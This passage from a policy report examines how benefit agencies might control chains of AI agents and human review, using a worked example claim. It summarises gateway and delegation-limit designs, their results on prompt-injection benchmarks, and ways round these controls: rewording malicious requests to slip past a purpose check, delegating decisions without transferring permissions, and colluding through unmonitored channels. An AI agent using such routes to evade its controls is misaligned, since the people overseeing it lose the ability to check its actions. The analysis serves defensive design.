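In Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent can open a file only if a chain of valid delegations connects it to a person who may open that file. The agent must also be working in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. Ibrahim and Li prove that, under their assumptions, no agent gets access without a chain to such a person. If that person withdraws their delegation, the agents below them in the chain lose the access that depended on it.

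The depth bound is optional and not part of the core design. The tests measured speed on chains with at most two hand-offs beyond the first agent, and they do not show what a depth bound prevents. The median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds even with about 786,000 recorded relationships, so checking every act is practical.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, builds a depth limit into a fuller design. In Barker's claim, it would work like this:

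1. A caseworker opens the claim, and a permissions service issues a signed grant. The grant lists the files, acts and kinds of data that the job may involve, the combinations of acts that are forbidden, the purpose of the job, and a budget that includes the maximum number of hand-offs.
2. When the coordinating agent delegates to the points agent, the service writes a new grant and counts one more hand-off against the limit. The agents cannot write or change grants themselves.
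3. Whenever an agent tries to act, a gateway between the agents and the agency's systems checks the act against the grant.
4. Once the chain has used up its hand-offs, the gateway blocks any agent further down.

The second step enforces attenuation, the rule that each hand-off may pass on only the same authority or less. The service does this by intersection, granting only the permissions that the delegating agent holds and the receiving agent's role also covers. Suppose the coordinating agent may read medical records, read claim forms, award points and draft letters, while the points agent's role covers claim forms, points and tax records. The points agent's grant will cover only claim forms and points. Prohibitions accumulate, so the points agent inherits every forbidden combination that applied to the coordinating agent.

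This example also shows a drawback of attenuation. The points agent can no longer open the medical records, so it cannot see that the summary left out the physiotherapist's note. Agents seem to lose less information along a chain when they can return to the original documents. An agency would therefore do better to restrict what its agents may change or send than what they may read about the claim they are handling.

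At the third step, the gateway checks six things: which agent is acting; whether the act falls within the grant and its budget without completing a forbidden combination; whether the act belongs to this task; whether it fits the declared purpose; whether a person has approved it, if it is high-impact; and whether the gateway can record it. If any check fails, the gateway blocks the act. It applies fixed rules and does not follow instructions in the agents' messages, so an agent cannot persuade it to make an exception.

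### Six ceilings and a short proof

The budget in Muruaga's design has six ceilings, which can fall along the delegation chain but never rise. The right-hand column gives invented settings for Barker's claim.

| Ceiling | What it limits | Possible setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation depth | Hand-offs after the person who starts the job | 3 |
| Cumulative damage | Total damage score of everything the agents touch | 0.5 |
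| Irreversible effects | Acts that nobody can undo | 1 |
| Sensitivity | The most sensitive class of data the agents may use | Medical |
| Combination across domains | Mixing work from separate areas | Benefits only |
| Computing cost | Spending on computing | £2 |

The damage score runs from 0 to 1. By default, 40 per cent of it reflects how many people or systems an act could affect, 40 per cent how hard the effect is to undo, and 20 per cent how sensitive the data are. Muruaga's examples include a score of 0.14 for an entry in one person's calendar and 0.88 for a company's main database.

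These weights suit a company that fears a large data breach better than they suit a benefit agency. A wrong refusal affects one person, and if that counts as 0.1 for reach, the refusal cannot score above 0.64, even if Barker loses her home because of it. An agency would need to set its own weights.

Suppose the agency assigns a damage score of 0.3 to opening Barker's file, 0.4 to sending a refusal and 0.1 to adding a note to the file. The caseworker's grant allows three hand-offs and a total damage score of up to 0.5. After the coordinating agent opens the file, 0.2 is left. Any agent whose grant covers notes can still add one, but none can send the refusal, so the claim has to go back to a person.

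That calculation keeps the ceiling at 0.5 all along the chain. Muruaga's cautious default instead multiplies it by 0.7 at each hand-off, which leaves much less:

| Who holds the grant | Hand-offs left | Left to spend with a fixed ceiling | Ceiling under the default | Left to spend under the default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caseworker | 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Coordinating agent | 2 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
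| Points agent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.245 | Nothing |
| An agent called by the points agent | 0 | 0.2 | 0.17 | Nothing |

Under the default, the coordinating agent cannot even add a note, and the points agent cannot take any action that has a damage score. The shrinking ceiling stops the chain before the hand-off counter does.

The proof that possible damage cannot grow along the chain is short. Call the set of things that agent *i* can damage *D*ᵢ. It contains everything in the agent's grant with a damage score no higher than *c*ᵢ − *s*ᵢ, where *c*ᵢ is the ceiling and *s*ᵢ is the amount already spent. At the next hand-off:

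- the grant covers the same things or fewer;
- the ceiling stays the same or falls;
- the new agent inherits what the chain has already spent, so *s* stays the same or rises.

The amount left to spend therefore cannot increase. The previous agent could have damaged anything the new agent can damage, so *D*ᵢ₊₁ lies inside *D*ᵢ. The same reasoning applies to every later hand-off.

The proof doesn't use the depth limit, so it would hold for a chain of two hundred agents. It also allows the possible damage to stay the same along the whole chain, as it does with a fixed ceiling.

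However, it covers only a single line of agents, and Barker's three sub-agents work side by side. If the service counted only each sub-agent's own acts and those of the agents above it, each could use the remaining 0.2. Together they could add 0.6, bringing the total for the claim to 0.9, above the ceiling of 0.5. To prevent this, the service has to keep one shared total for the whole claim.

### What 3,154 tests measured

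Muruaga evaluated the design on 3,154 instances, most of them from public benchmarks of attacks on AI agents.

| Test | Instances | Design | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delegation chains | 99 | Scripted chains with 2 to 8 hand-offs; the gateway should allow 23 and block 76 | All 99 as expected |
| InjecAgent | 1,054 | Fixed attack cases with no live model | Attack success fell from 100% to 29% |
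| Agent Security Bench | 400 | Fixed attack cases with no live model | Attack success fell from 100% to 15% |
| AgentDojo, security | 609 | Live model, with the harmful act inserted as if an attacker already controlled the model | 3% of attacks succeeded |
| AgentDojo, usefulness | 949 | Live model doing ordinary tasks | Completion fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points |
| Muruaga's own cases | 43 | 24 attacks designed with full knowledge of the system, and 19 acts it should allow | 23 of the 24 attacks blocked |

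The two AgentDojo groups overlap, so there are fewer than 3,154 separate cases.

Usefulness fell by 13.9 points when the gateway blocked every act that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when the test simulated a person giving approval. The stricter setting affected banking tasks most, reducing completion from 69 to 50 per cent. Unlike a real caseworker, the simulated person approved immediately and cost nothing. Computing time is a much smaller drawback, as 99 per cent of the gateway's decisions took less than a quarter of a millisecond on an otherwise idle machine.

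These results are good evidence for checking agents' acts outside the model, but weak evidence for limiting depth. Only the 99 scripted cases, about 3 per cent of the total, mainly test delegation chains. Muruaga's own 43 cases also include an attempt to act beyond the depth limit, which the gateway blocked. These tests show that the software enforces its rules, but not that a limit of three prevents more harm than a limit of eight. Muruaga also compared the design with Progent, a system that does not narrow permissions at each hand-off. On the tests available for both, neither let an attack succeed, and Progent completed slightly more of the ordinary tasks.

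### A version for federal agencies

*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a similar system for US federal agencies, using a disability-benefit claim as an example. An intake agent receives a citizen's request and passes part of it to a records agent. The records agent may look up records but not check eligibility, and may return only certain kinds of output, such as a summary or a count. Each grant of authority also contains a digital fingerprint of the one before it, so an investigator can trace any action back to the original request.

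Three of the system's checks matter most in the tests. The first compares the wording of each delegated task with the citizen's request to assess whether the task still serves the same purpose. The second allows only listed operations, and the third allows only listed kinds of output.

Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios from 13 areas of federal work; 150 scenarios were attacks and 366 were legitimate. The three checks together caught every attack and blocked nothing legitimate. The check on operations alone caught 87 per cent of the attacks. The check on purpose, using a standard language model, and the check on output each caught 13 per cent.

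The check on purpose is the weak point. In a separate test, the standard model detected 1.7 per cent of malicious requests. After further training on 190 examples of government delegation, it detected 88 per cent of malicious requests that were not in its training data. But when Patil reworded 23 malicious requests to sound harmless, the check caught only three, or 13 per cent. Patil does not specify which version of the model was tested on the reworded requests, so the 88 and 13 per cent figures may not be comparable. The full system still stopped these attacks, because the other two checks do not depend on wording.

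Better training may not solve this problem, because some requests are ambiguous. One of Patil's examples is "Assess applicant records for potential program ineligibility". A benefit agency could send that instruction for a routine review or to find excuses to refuse people.

SentinelAgent's design makes long delegation chains traceable but does not prevent them, since its listed checks include no maximum depth. One of Patil's robustness tests used a chain of depth 32, and the system could reconstruct a chain of 33 in a fraction of a millisecond.

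*Bounded Agents* and *SentinelAgent* each have a single author, and neither reports a replication by another group. Patil designed both the defence and the benchmark, and built each category of attack so that at least one of the three checks could catch it. A perfect score on such a benchmark shows that the parts work as intended, but not how well the system would stop other kinds of attack. Patil acknowledges this and says a benchmark built by outsiders would be stronger evidence. Muruaga relied more on other people's benchmarks, but none of the data came from a system in real use. Both say they have made their code public, so other researchers can check the results.

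### Is depth the right thing to limit?

A cap on hand-offs takes few resources to enforce, needs no damage scores, and is easy for an auditor to understand. It prevents endless delegation and limits the number of agents in a chain that an attacker could take over. If each agent independently had a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, the chance of at least one compromised agent would be about 3 per cent in a chain of three and 18 per cent in a chain of twenty.

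But a cap on depth does not limit the total number of agents. Suppose the caseworker delegates to one coordinating agent, which delegates to ten others, and each of those delegates to ten more. No line has more than three hand-offs, yet there are 111 agents, and the chance that at least one is compromised is 67 per cent. The cap would permit this arrangement but forbid the line of twenty, which is much less likely to include a compromised agent.

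A depth limit could also encourage worse designs. An agency that had reached its limit could merge three narrow agents into one that holds all their permissions. This would remove a hand-off, but an attacker who took over the merged agent would gain all those permissions at once.

The counter also counts only transfers of authority, so an agent can delegate a decision without increasing the count. The points agent could describe Barker's case to another agent, ask how many points to award and enter the answer itself. The other agent would have made the decision, but the count would stay the same because it received no permission. Patil leaves open the related problem that agents may collude through channels the system does not monitor. Muruaga's gateway checks for forbidden combinations only within a single session, so it can miss one that agents spread over several.

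The software also counts hand-offs from whoever started the job, rather than from the last person who exercised judgment. A caseworker who opens three hundred claims in an afternoon, with one click each, therefore gives the agents three new hand-offs on each claim.

The most serious gap is that an agent can do harm with permissions it properly holds. In the InjecAgent tests, Muruaga's gateway blocked every attempt to steal data, but 60 per cent of the attacks that did direct harm still succeeded, because each needed only one action the agent was allowed to take. Barker's refusal is a similar case without an attacker. The points agent is allowed to award points, but it awards 6 and the total is wrong. The gateway would not block this, because the delegation chain is short and every signature is valid.

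A cap is therefore a useful backstop against runaway delegation, but it is a poor main safeguard for benefit claims, where the most likely harm is that an authorised agent gets an ordinary decision wrong.

### Oversight that depends on the task

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes matching oversight to the task, based on factors such as how easily someone can check the result and whether anyone can undo it. Under this proposal, the system may give a failed task to another agent if the task is reversible, but must stop or call a person if the task is irreversible and important.

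When nobody can check a piece of work precisely, the paper recommends dividing it until someone can check every part. Dividing the work may add hand-offs, so a strict cap on delegation depth could prevent the division needed to check it.

The paper also proposes a "liability firebreak" for long chains. At certain points, an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person at the top for new authority. Unlike a fixed depth limit, a firebreak can go wherever the stakes rise. But software cannot pay compensation, so in government the liability would fall on the contractor or the agency. A contractor paid per claim might prefer to pay compensation occasionally than to pause every case. Asking for new authority works only if the person reads the request before approving it.

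For Barker, this approach would separate two tasks that fall under the same depth limit. Sorting her 38 documents is easy to check and repeat, so a long chain would do little harm. Whether she can work "reliably" is hard to check, and lost income is hard to make up for, so a person should decide that question however short the chain is.

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", a set of acts that an institution approves in advance. An act is inside the envelope if it meets four conditions:

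- it is what the person actually asked for;
- it rests on evidence that the institution accepts;
- it follows a permitted procedure;
- the agent has the authority to do it.

Inside the envelope, the agent may act without asking for approval. At the edge, it must ask. Outside the envelope, it must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing. In their example, a travel-booking agent may rebook a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, but it needs approval to rebook an international flight.

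An agent often cannot be certain that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require more confidence for riskier acts. An agency might require 90 per cent confidence before an agent files a document and 99 per cent before it refuses a claim. An agent that was 95 per cent confident could file Barker's papers but not refuse her claim. The envelope can also forbid combinations of acts that are harmless on their own, such as the same person drafting and approving a payment.

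The condition on evidence is the most useful for Barker. The agency could require every refusal to rest on the full file. A refusal based only on a summary would fall outside the envelope, whether the chain had one hand-off or ten. Unlike a depth limit, this requirement deals directly with the missing note.

Somebody has to estimate the confidence, and the estimate may be wrong. If the points agent estimates its own, it may be 99 per cent confident that a missing specialist's letter means a mild illness. The policy may also be wrong. If the agency's rules treated the missing letter as proof of a mild illness, the refusal would be inside the envelope. Armesto and Kolb accept that an authorised act may still be unjust. Their paper is conceptual and reports no test of a working system, so the evidence for envelopes is weaker than the evidence for Muruaga's gateway.

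An agency can combine these approaches. The gateway could enforce the depth cap alongside many of the envelope's rules, including a rule that no agent may send a refusal.

### What official guidance says

The American standards institute NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 and was still collecting public comments when Patil wrote that spring. Patil matched 20 of NIST's existing security controls to chains of agents. These include minimum permissions, event logs and separation of duties, but none sets a maximum number of hand-offs.

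In a governance framework for agentic AI published in January 2026, Singapore asks organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before deploying it.

The OECD working group on agentic AI in government, announced in September 2026, is still trying to establish what good practice looks like. Its members do not expect agents to develop the same way in every country, so a common international limit on delegation depth is unlikely soon.

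A government that wants a cap will probably have to choose the number itself. If a caseworker starts Barker's claim, there are two hand-offs, one from her to the coordinating agent and one from that agent to the sub-agents. A cap of three would allow one more. If a contractor later asked for a fourth, the agency could require the contractor to explain what the extra agent would do and who would check its work.

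## Can human reviewers catch a system's errors?

Suppose a caseworker at Joan Barker's agency checks 1,000 decisions by its agents, and 50 of them are wrong. The caseworker corrects 40 per cent of the wrong ones, which removes 20 mistakes, but also overturns 3 per cent of the 950 right ones, which introduces 28 or 29 new ones. The total rises from 50 wrong decisions to 58 or 59, so the review has made the agency less accurate.

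Most people would ask how many errors she finds, and two in five doesn't sound bad. But right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a low rate of mistaken overrides does a lot of damage. Let *e* be the share of the system's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of right decisions that she overturns. Her review reduces errors only if

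*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

With *c* at 40 per cent and *f* at 3 per cent, this holds only when the system is wrong in more than about 7 per cent of cases. The same caseworker therefore helps a poor system and harms a good one:

| Wrong before review, per 1,000 | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes added | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 80 | 24 | 144 |
| 50 | 20 | 28 or 29 | About 58 |
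| 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |

An agency that upgrades its agents can't assume that the reviewers who used to help still do.

The count weights all mistakes equally, though some may be worse than others. If the 1,000 decisions are all refusals, each correction restores an income to someone who cannot work, while each mistaken override pays someone who does not qualify. A government might accept 28 wrong payments to reverse 20 wrong refusals. In that case it has chosen to apply the statute more generously, and it should not describe the result as a gain in accuracy.

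### Fair and unfair advice in hiring and lending

Some of the strongest evidence against relying on reviewers comes from a 2023 experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. The experiment involved 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

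The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants, who spent five minutes adding up numbers and then played a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs, and earned more if the chosen applicant had done well at the sums or paid back more.

About a third of the professionals chose without help. Another third saw grades from a fair AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a discriminatory AI, which used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but they were as likely to follow its advice as the second group was to follow the fair AI's. Professionals who chose without help tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI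 removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

The professionals did not follow either AI closely. Even when it graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias. Even this weak influence reversed the preference between men and women.

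That is a bad combination for a benefit agency, because its reviewers could ignore most of the good advice and still absorb some of the bias. But the experiment does not measure how many errors reviewers catch. A grade that uses gender is discriminatory, but it may still correctly predict who will add up more numbers. The discriminatory AI was the more accurate of the two in the researchers' own checks, although they did not test either on separate data. The professionals also had money at stake, which gave them a reason to follow the discriminatory AI. The experiment is better evidence on whether reviewers will defend a value that a system ignores than on whether they can spot a factual mistake.

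Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest one reason they might not defend it. They saw their job as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions had turned out well.

### A score in child protection

*Better Together? A Field Experiment on Human-Algorithm Interaction in Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a more encouraging result from a randomised trial in Colorado. Each weekday morning, teams of about five social workers in one county review new reports of suspected abuse or neglect and decide which families to investigate. They can investigate about 30 per cent. An algorithmic tool gave each child a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chance that the authorities would remove the child from home within two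 years.

The trial covered 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals between November 2020 and March 2022. The researchers randomly assigned whole households, so siblings were in the same group. Teams could look up the score for only one of the two groups.

Children in the group with scores had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions involving injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100 (p = 0.068). The researchers also combined six kinds of hospital visit into an index of harm, which fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). Neither result is conclusive alone, but all six kinds of visit became less frequent.

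The teams achieved this by choosing better among children with similar scores, not by investigating more families or picking the children with the highest scores. Investigators found injuries on about 11 per cent of the children they visited, compared with 6 per cent in the group without scores. Children the teams decided not to investigate also seemed to come to less harm afterwards. The benefits came mostly in complicated referrals, such as those where the team had noted uncertainty.

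In those notes, teams that had the score wrote more often about siblings, custody and recent changes in the family. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score helped because workers didn't have to piece together a family's history and could give more attention to the new report.

The law did not allow a group in which decisions were based only on the score, so Grimon and Mills had to estimate whether using the score alone would have worked even better. They ranked the children whose teams had no score by their risk scores, and imagined investigating the 30 per cent with the highest risk. Where this matched the team's decision, they knew what happened to the child. Where the team had investigated a child outside the top 30 per cent, they assumed that skipping the visit would have done no harm, which favours the score. For children in the top 30 per cent whom the team had not investigated, they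 tried a range of possible benefits from a visit.

Under realistic assumptions, teams with the tool still did better than the score alone, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. The people probably improved on the score's results, because the method favored the score, but the trial does not prove it.

### Why the results differed

| | Hiring and lending | Child protection |
| --- | --- | --- |
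| What people knew that the tool did not | Nothing relevant to the choice | The new allegation |
| Who decided | One person online | A team of about five, which had to agree |
| What the tool produced | Grades that pointed to one applicant | A risk score, with no recommended decision |
| Whether people had to use it | Grades appeared with every pair | Teams could ignore it, but recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases |
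| What people knew about its inputs | A separate grade for each characteristic | That it mainly summarised the family's past contact with the authorities |

The first row looks the most important. The professionals saw only what the AI had seen, plus its grades, so they could improve on its reasoning but had no facts to add. The social workers had just heard a colleague read out the hotline's record of the new allegation, and they knew that the score did not account for it. The model used several hundred pieces of data, but a team could remember that they were all about the past, which made it easier to judge when the score was missing something.

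Discussion may have helped too, because a worker who wants to depart from the score has to persuade four colleagues. But nobody has varied these features one at a time. Grimon and Mills had no individual workers to compare with the teams. Larger teams appeared to benefit more, but the difference could be due to chance.

The social workers also made the decision themselves, with a number to help them, rather than reviewing someone else's. Barker's caseworker opens a file that already contains a refusal and has to find a reason to overturn it. To copy the Colorado trial, an agency could have its agents produce a timeline of Barker's illness and treatment, with no points total, and leave the decision to a small team of caseworkers.

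### Judges who overrule risk scores

The most evidence on overrides comes from American bail judges. They decide whether to release a defendant before trial, often after seeing a score that predicts whether he will miss a court date or commit another crime.

Researchers cannot simply count the judges' mistakes, because nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) addresses this problem using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The court assigns cases to judges roughly at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The paper uses the outcomes under lenient judges to estimate what defendants detained by stricter judges would have done if released.

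They then compared each judge with the score at the judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 per cent of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the court had instead released the 83 per cent with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency, because a judge whose only difference from the score was a preference for releasing more people would do exactly as well as the score.

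The judges overrode 18 per cent of recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. When they overrode the score, nearly 70 per cent of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random, and 90 per cent did worse than the score, but the remaining 10 per cent did better than the score.

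The more skilled judges made better use of facts that the score left out. They overrode the score about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

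This fits the comparison between the two earlier experiments. Judges in this city usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes. The report contained some facts that the score didn't include, but most judges used them badly. Extra information seems necessary but not sufficient for a useful override.

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems at first to contradict these findings. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 bail decisions in which chance determined whether the judge saw a risk-assessment tool's score and recommendation. Seeing them did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and the tool alone did worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. A large language model also did worse than the judge, though it dated from 2024 or earlier.

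The trial could compare accuracy without knowing what defendants who had to pay bail would have done if released without it. The number of times the judge demanded bail unnecessarily equals the number of harmless defendants minus the number of those released without bail. Nobody knows how many defendants are harmless. But because the trial assigned cases to the two groups at random, the proportion of harmless defendants should be about the same in both, and it cancels out when researchers subtract one group's error rate from the other's.

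The two studies also measure different things. Angelova and colleagues test how well the score ranks defendants at the judge's release rate. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the tool's recommendations, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. In cases where the judge did not see the tool's recommendation, the tool recommended cash bail in 36.5 per cent and the judge imposed it in 25 per cent. A score can rank people well and still give bad advice if the threshold is set too low. The Dane County trial is also weaker evidence about judges in general because, as Grimon and Mills note, it evaluated only one.

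*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the wider research on courts. It finds that risk scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them, and that there is little sign that judges rely on them too much. In one Virginia study it cites, the influence of the recommendations declined over time. The review was not a systematic search, and most of the research is American, but the findings count against the assumption that officials will always defer to a machine.

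Reviewers may sometimes follow a system's recommendation more to avoid blame than because they believe it is right. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that when bail judges received a lenient recommendation, lenient decisions in borderline cases rose by 30 to 40 per cent. One explanation is that judges who release someone on the tool's advice are less likely to be blamed if the release goes wrong. At Barker's agency the same incentive could work against claimants, because a caseworker who overturns a refusal will have to justify the payment.

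### Why a low override rate proves nothing by itself

Agencies can easily count how often staff overrule a system, and critics often treat a low rate as proof that review is a sham. Polish clerks overrode an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three profiles in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to early figures in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Spanish police officers departed from VioGén's domestic violence risk assessments in about 5 per cent of cases.

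Suppose three reviewers each overrule 48 of 1,000 decisions, close to the Spanish rate, and that 50 of the 1,000 were wrong to begin with:

| Reviewer | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Wrong after review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An expert | 40 | 8 | 18 |
| The caseworker in the opening example | 20 | 28 | 58 |
| Someone who picks files at random | 2 | 46 | 94 |

The override rate does not distinguish these three. In the mid-Atlantic city, for example, the best and worst judges overrode the score about equally often.

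A reviewer's agreement with a system does not show that the system influenced the reviewer. The Dane County judge made the decision the tool recommended in about 75 per cent of cases when shown the recommendation, and in 70 per cent when not shown it. Seeing the recommendation accounts for only about 6 percentage points of the agreement.

An override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors reviewers can have corrected, but interpreting it requires an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Clerks in Poland changed fewer than 1 per cent of job seekers' profiles. If 5 per cent of the profiles were wrong, the clerks must have left more than four in five errors uncorrected, even if every change was right. If only 1 per cent were wrong, they could have corrected nearly all the errors.

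In Poland, the best evidence of a problem is the conditions in which the clerks worked. AlgorithmWatch reports that the clerks feared their supervisors and mostly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. According to HIIG, a German research institute, the rules also made it difficult to change the category the algorithm had assigned to a person. These conditions make it more likely that errors went uncorrected, but they don't show how many did.

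### How much work can a reviewer do?

In the Colorado trial, about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more. A 15-minute discussion in a team of five uses 75 minutes of staff time, almost a hundred times the 48 seconds a caseworker has for each file when approving three hundred refusals in an afternoon.

Barker's agency decides 100,000 claims a year. At 40 minutes each, fully reviewing every claim would take about 67,000 hours, or 33 people working 2,000 hours a year each. An agency that used to employ 200 caseworkers can afford that. But if it has kept only 20, they have an average of 24 minutes per claim, even if they do nothing but review claims.

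If AI agents ask for approval ten times during each claim, the 20 caseworkers have less than two and a half minutes for each request. They would also see the claim in fragments, so someone who approves a summary in one request and a points total in another may never compare either with the file. If a file takes forty minutes to read, it may be quicker for a caseworker to decide the claim afresh than to check every message between the agents, and doing so would catch an omission that no message mentions.

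The experiments on hiring, child protection and bail showed each person or team one tool's score or advice at a time and did not involve AI agents. People may not be able to supervise a chain of agents as well as the Colorado teams used a score, because a caseworker may not know which agent made a mistake or what information it had.

Reviewers may also pay less attention as a system improves. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports an experiment in which recruiters who worked with a lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their own performance. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of this effect. Dell'Acqua concludes that people and AI together may sometimes get the best results with a lower-quality AI. An agency could achieve some of this effect by planting errors that never reach a claimant. It could not defend giving claimants worse decisions to keep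 reviewers attentive.

### Testing reviewers with known errors

An agency can find out whether review helps by rereading only the files where reviewers overrode the system. If each decision is either a grant or a refusal, every override either removes a mistake or adds one. Review therefore improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In the opening example, 20 out of about 48 were right, or 41 per cent.

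The agency could take a random sample of 400 overrides and ask experienced caseworkers to decide those claims from the full file, without telling them which answer came from the agents and which from the reviewer. This would take about 270 hours. The margin of error would be around five percentage points, so if the true figure were 41 per cent, the sample result would usually be clearly below half.

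Rereading overrides says nothing about the errors that reviewers let through. To measure those, the agency can insert invented claims with mistakes that it already knows about, and count how many the reviewers correct. The Dutch data protection authority has suggested such a test. The details affect whether the result means anything:

- The mistakes should resemble real ones. Half might be errors in adding up points, and half might involve a document that an agent left out of its summary. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second has an average of 45 per cent, which would hide the failure that cost Barker her benefit.
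- They should be rare, because reviewers who meet a mistake in every tenth file will be more alert than usual. If one file in a hundred is a test, the agency could place 100 tests in about five weeks.
- Reviewers should know that tests take place, but not which files are tests. They should see the results afterwards, since EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

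A hundred tests would measure the overall correction rate to within about ten percentage points, but they would not rank individual caseworkers fairly, because most would see only a few tests. Angelova and colleagues had tens of thousands of cases and still found their estimates for individual judges generally too imprecise to use. The test results are more useful for changing how the agency organises review. For example, if reviewers miss documents that an agent left out, the agency can show them the full file before the summary.

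To reduce mistaken overrides, a second caseworker could check each override before it takes effect. Suppose she confirms 90 per cent of the correct overrides and 30 per cent of the mistaken ones. Of the 20 corrections in the opening example, 18 would stand, along with 8 or 9 of the new mistakes. The agency would end up with about 41 wrong decisions instead of 58, and the second check would take about 32 extra hours per thousand claims.

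## Do explanations show how a decision was made, and what does interpretability cost?

A caseworker who suspects that Joan Barker's refusal is wrong needs to find out what caused it. If a points table produced the score, she can add up the points herself. If an opaque statistical model produced it, she needs a second program to estimate which facts mattered. A language model can write an explanation of its own decision, but the explanation may leave out what determined the result.

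### A score that anyone can add up

Suppose the agency replaced its points agent with a table, and claimants needed 8 points:

| Fact in the file | Points | Barker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GP confirms a long-term illness | 2 | 2 |
| Cannot manage stairs in at least one week in four | 2 | 2 |
| Cannot stand for an hour | 2 | 2 |
| Falls in the past year | 2 | 0 |
| Specialist's letter from the past year | 3 | 0 |
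| Needs help to wash or dress | 3 | 0 |
| Total | | 6 |

The caseworker can see that Barker would reach 8 with evidence of falls and 9 with a specialist's letter. She can also see that the letter unfairly earns more points than being unable to stand for an hour, although having one depends partly on the length of the waiting list. A table can be easy to follow and still unfair, but a tribunal or a legislator can find the fault by reading it. They cannot tell from the table that the physiotherapist's note is missing, because falls score zero whether Barker never fell or an agent dropped the evidence.

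Analysts can derive such a table from past decisions. Logistic regression gives each fact a weight, adds up the weights that apply to a claimant and compares the total with a cut-off. Suppose the weights for the first four facts are 0.58, 0.63, 0.55 and 0.62, and the cut-off is 2.4. Dividing everything by 0.3 and rounding gives 2 points for each fact and a threshold of 8. If someone restored the note about falls, Barker's exact weights would add up to 2.38, just below the cut-off, but her rounded points would reach 8, so rounding would change the result in her favour. Making a table simple enough to add up in one's head will therefore change the results for some borderline claimants.

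### How much accuracy does a simple model give up?

Rudin denies that an interpretable model must be less accurate, which leaves each agency to measure any loss of accuracy for its own task. Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, using national data on Danish college admissions. They used school grades to predict which students would complete their degrees, and scored each method by how often it would rank a graduate above a dropout, a test on which guessing would score 50 per cent.

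| Method | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Grade average plus the chosen programme | Up to 64.6% |
| LSTM, an older neural network that reads grades in sequence | 67.4% |
| Logistic regression | 68.5% |
| Boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees | 68.5% |
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models | 69.6% |

The simplest of the four learned models tied with boosted trees and beat one of the two neural networks. The transformer still led by 1.1 percentage points, a difference too large to be explained by chance but equal to 11 more correct rankings per 1,000 pairs of students. Replacing the grade average with logistic regression gained about four points. Giving the simpler models more information, such as family background and the student's other applications, gained up to 1.2 points, about as much as switching to the transformer.

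Logistic regression is easier to follow than a transformer but harder to follow than a six-line table, which would probably score somewhat lower. Degree completion is also a recorded fact, whereas nobody records whether Barker can work "reliably".

Other research does not settle whether interpretable models are less accurate in general. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, studied machine learning for public policy and found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability. They also did not find interpretable models more explainable, so a simple model may still need explaining. Babic and Cohen (2023) accept that an interpretable model will sometimes be less accurate, in medicine and elsewhere. They would rather accept that loss of accuracy openly than rely on after-the-fact explanations of opaque models, which they call "fool's gold".

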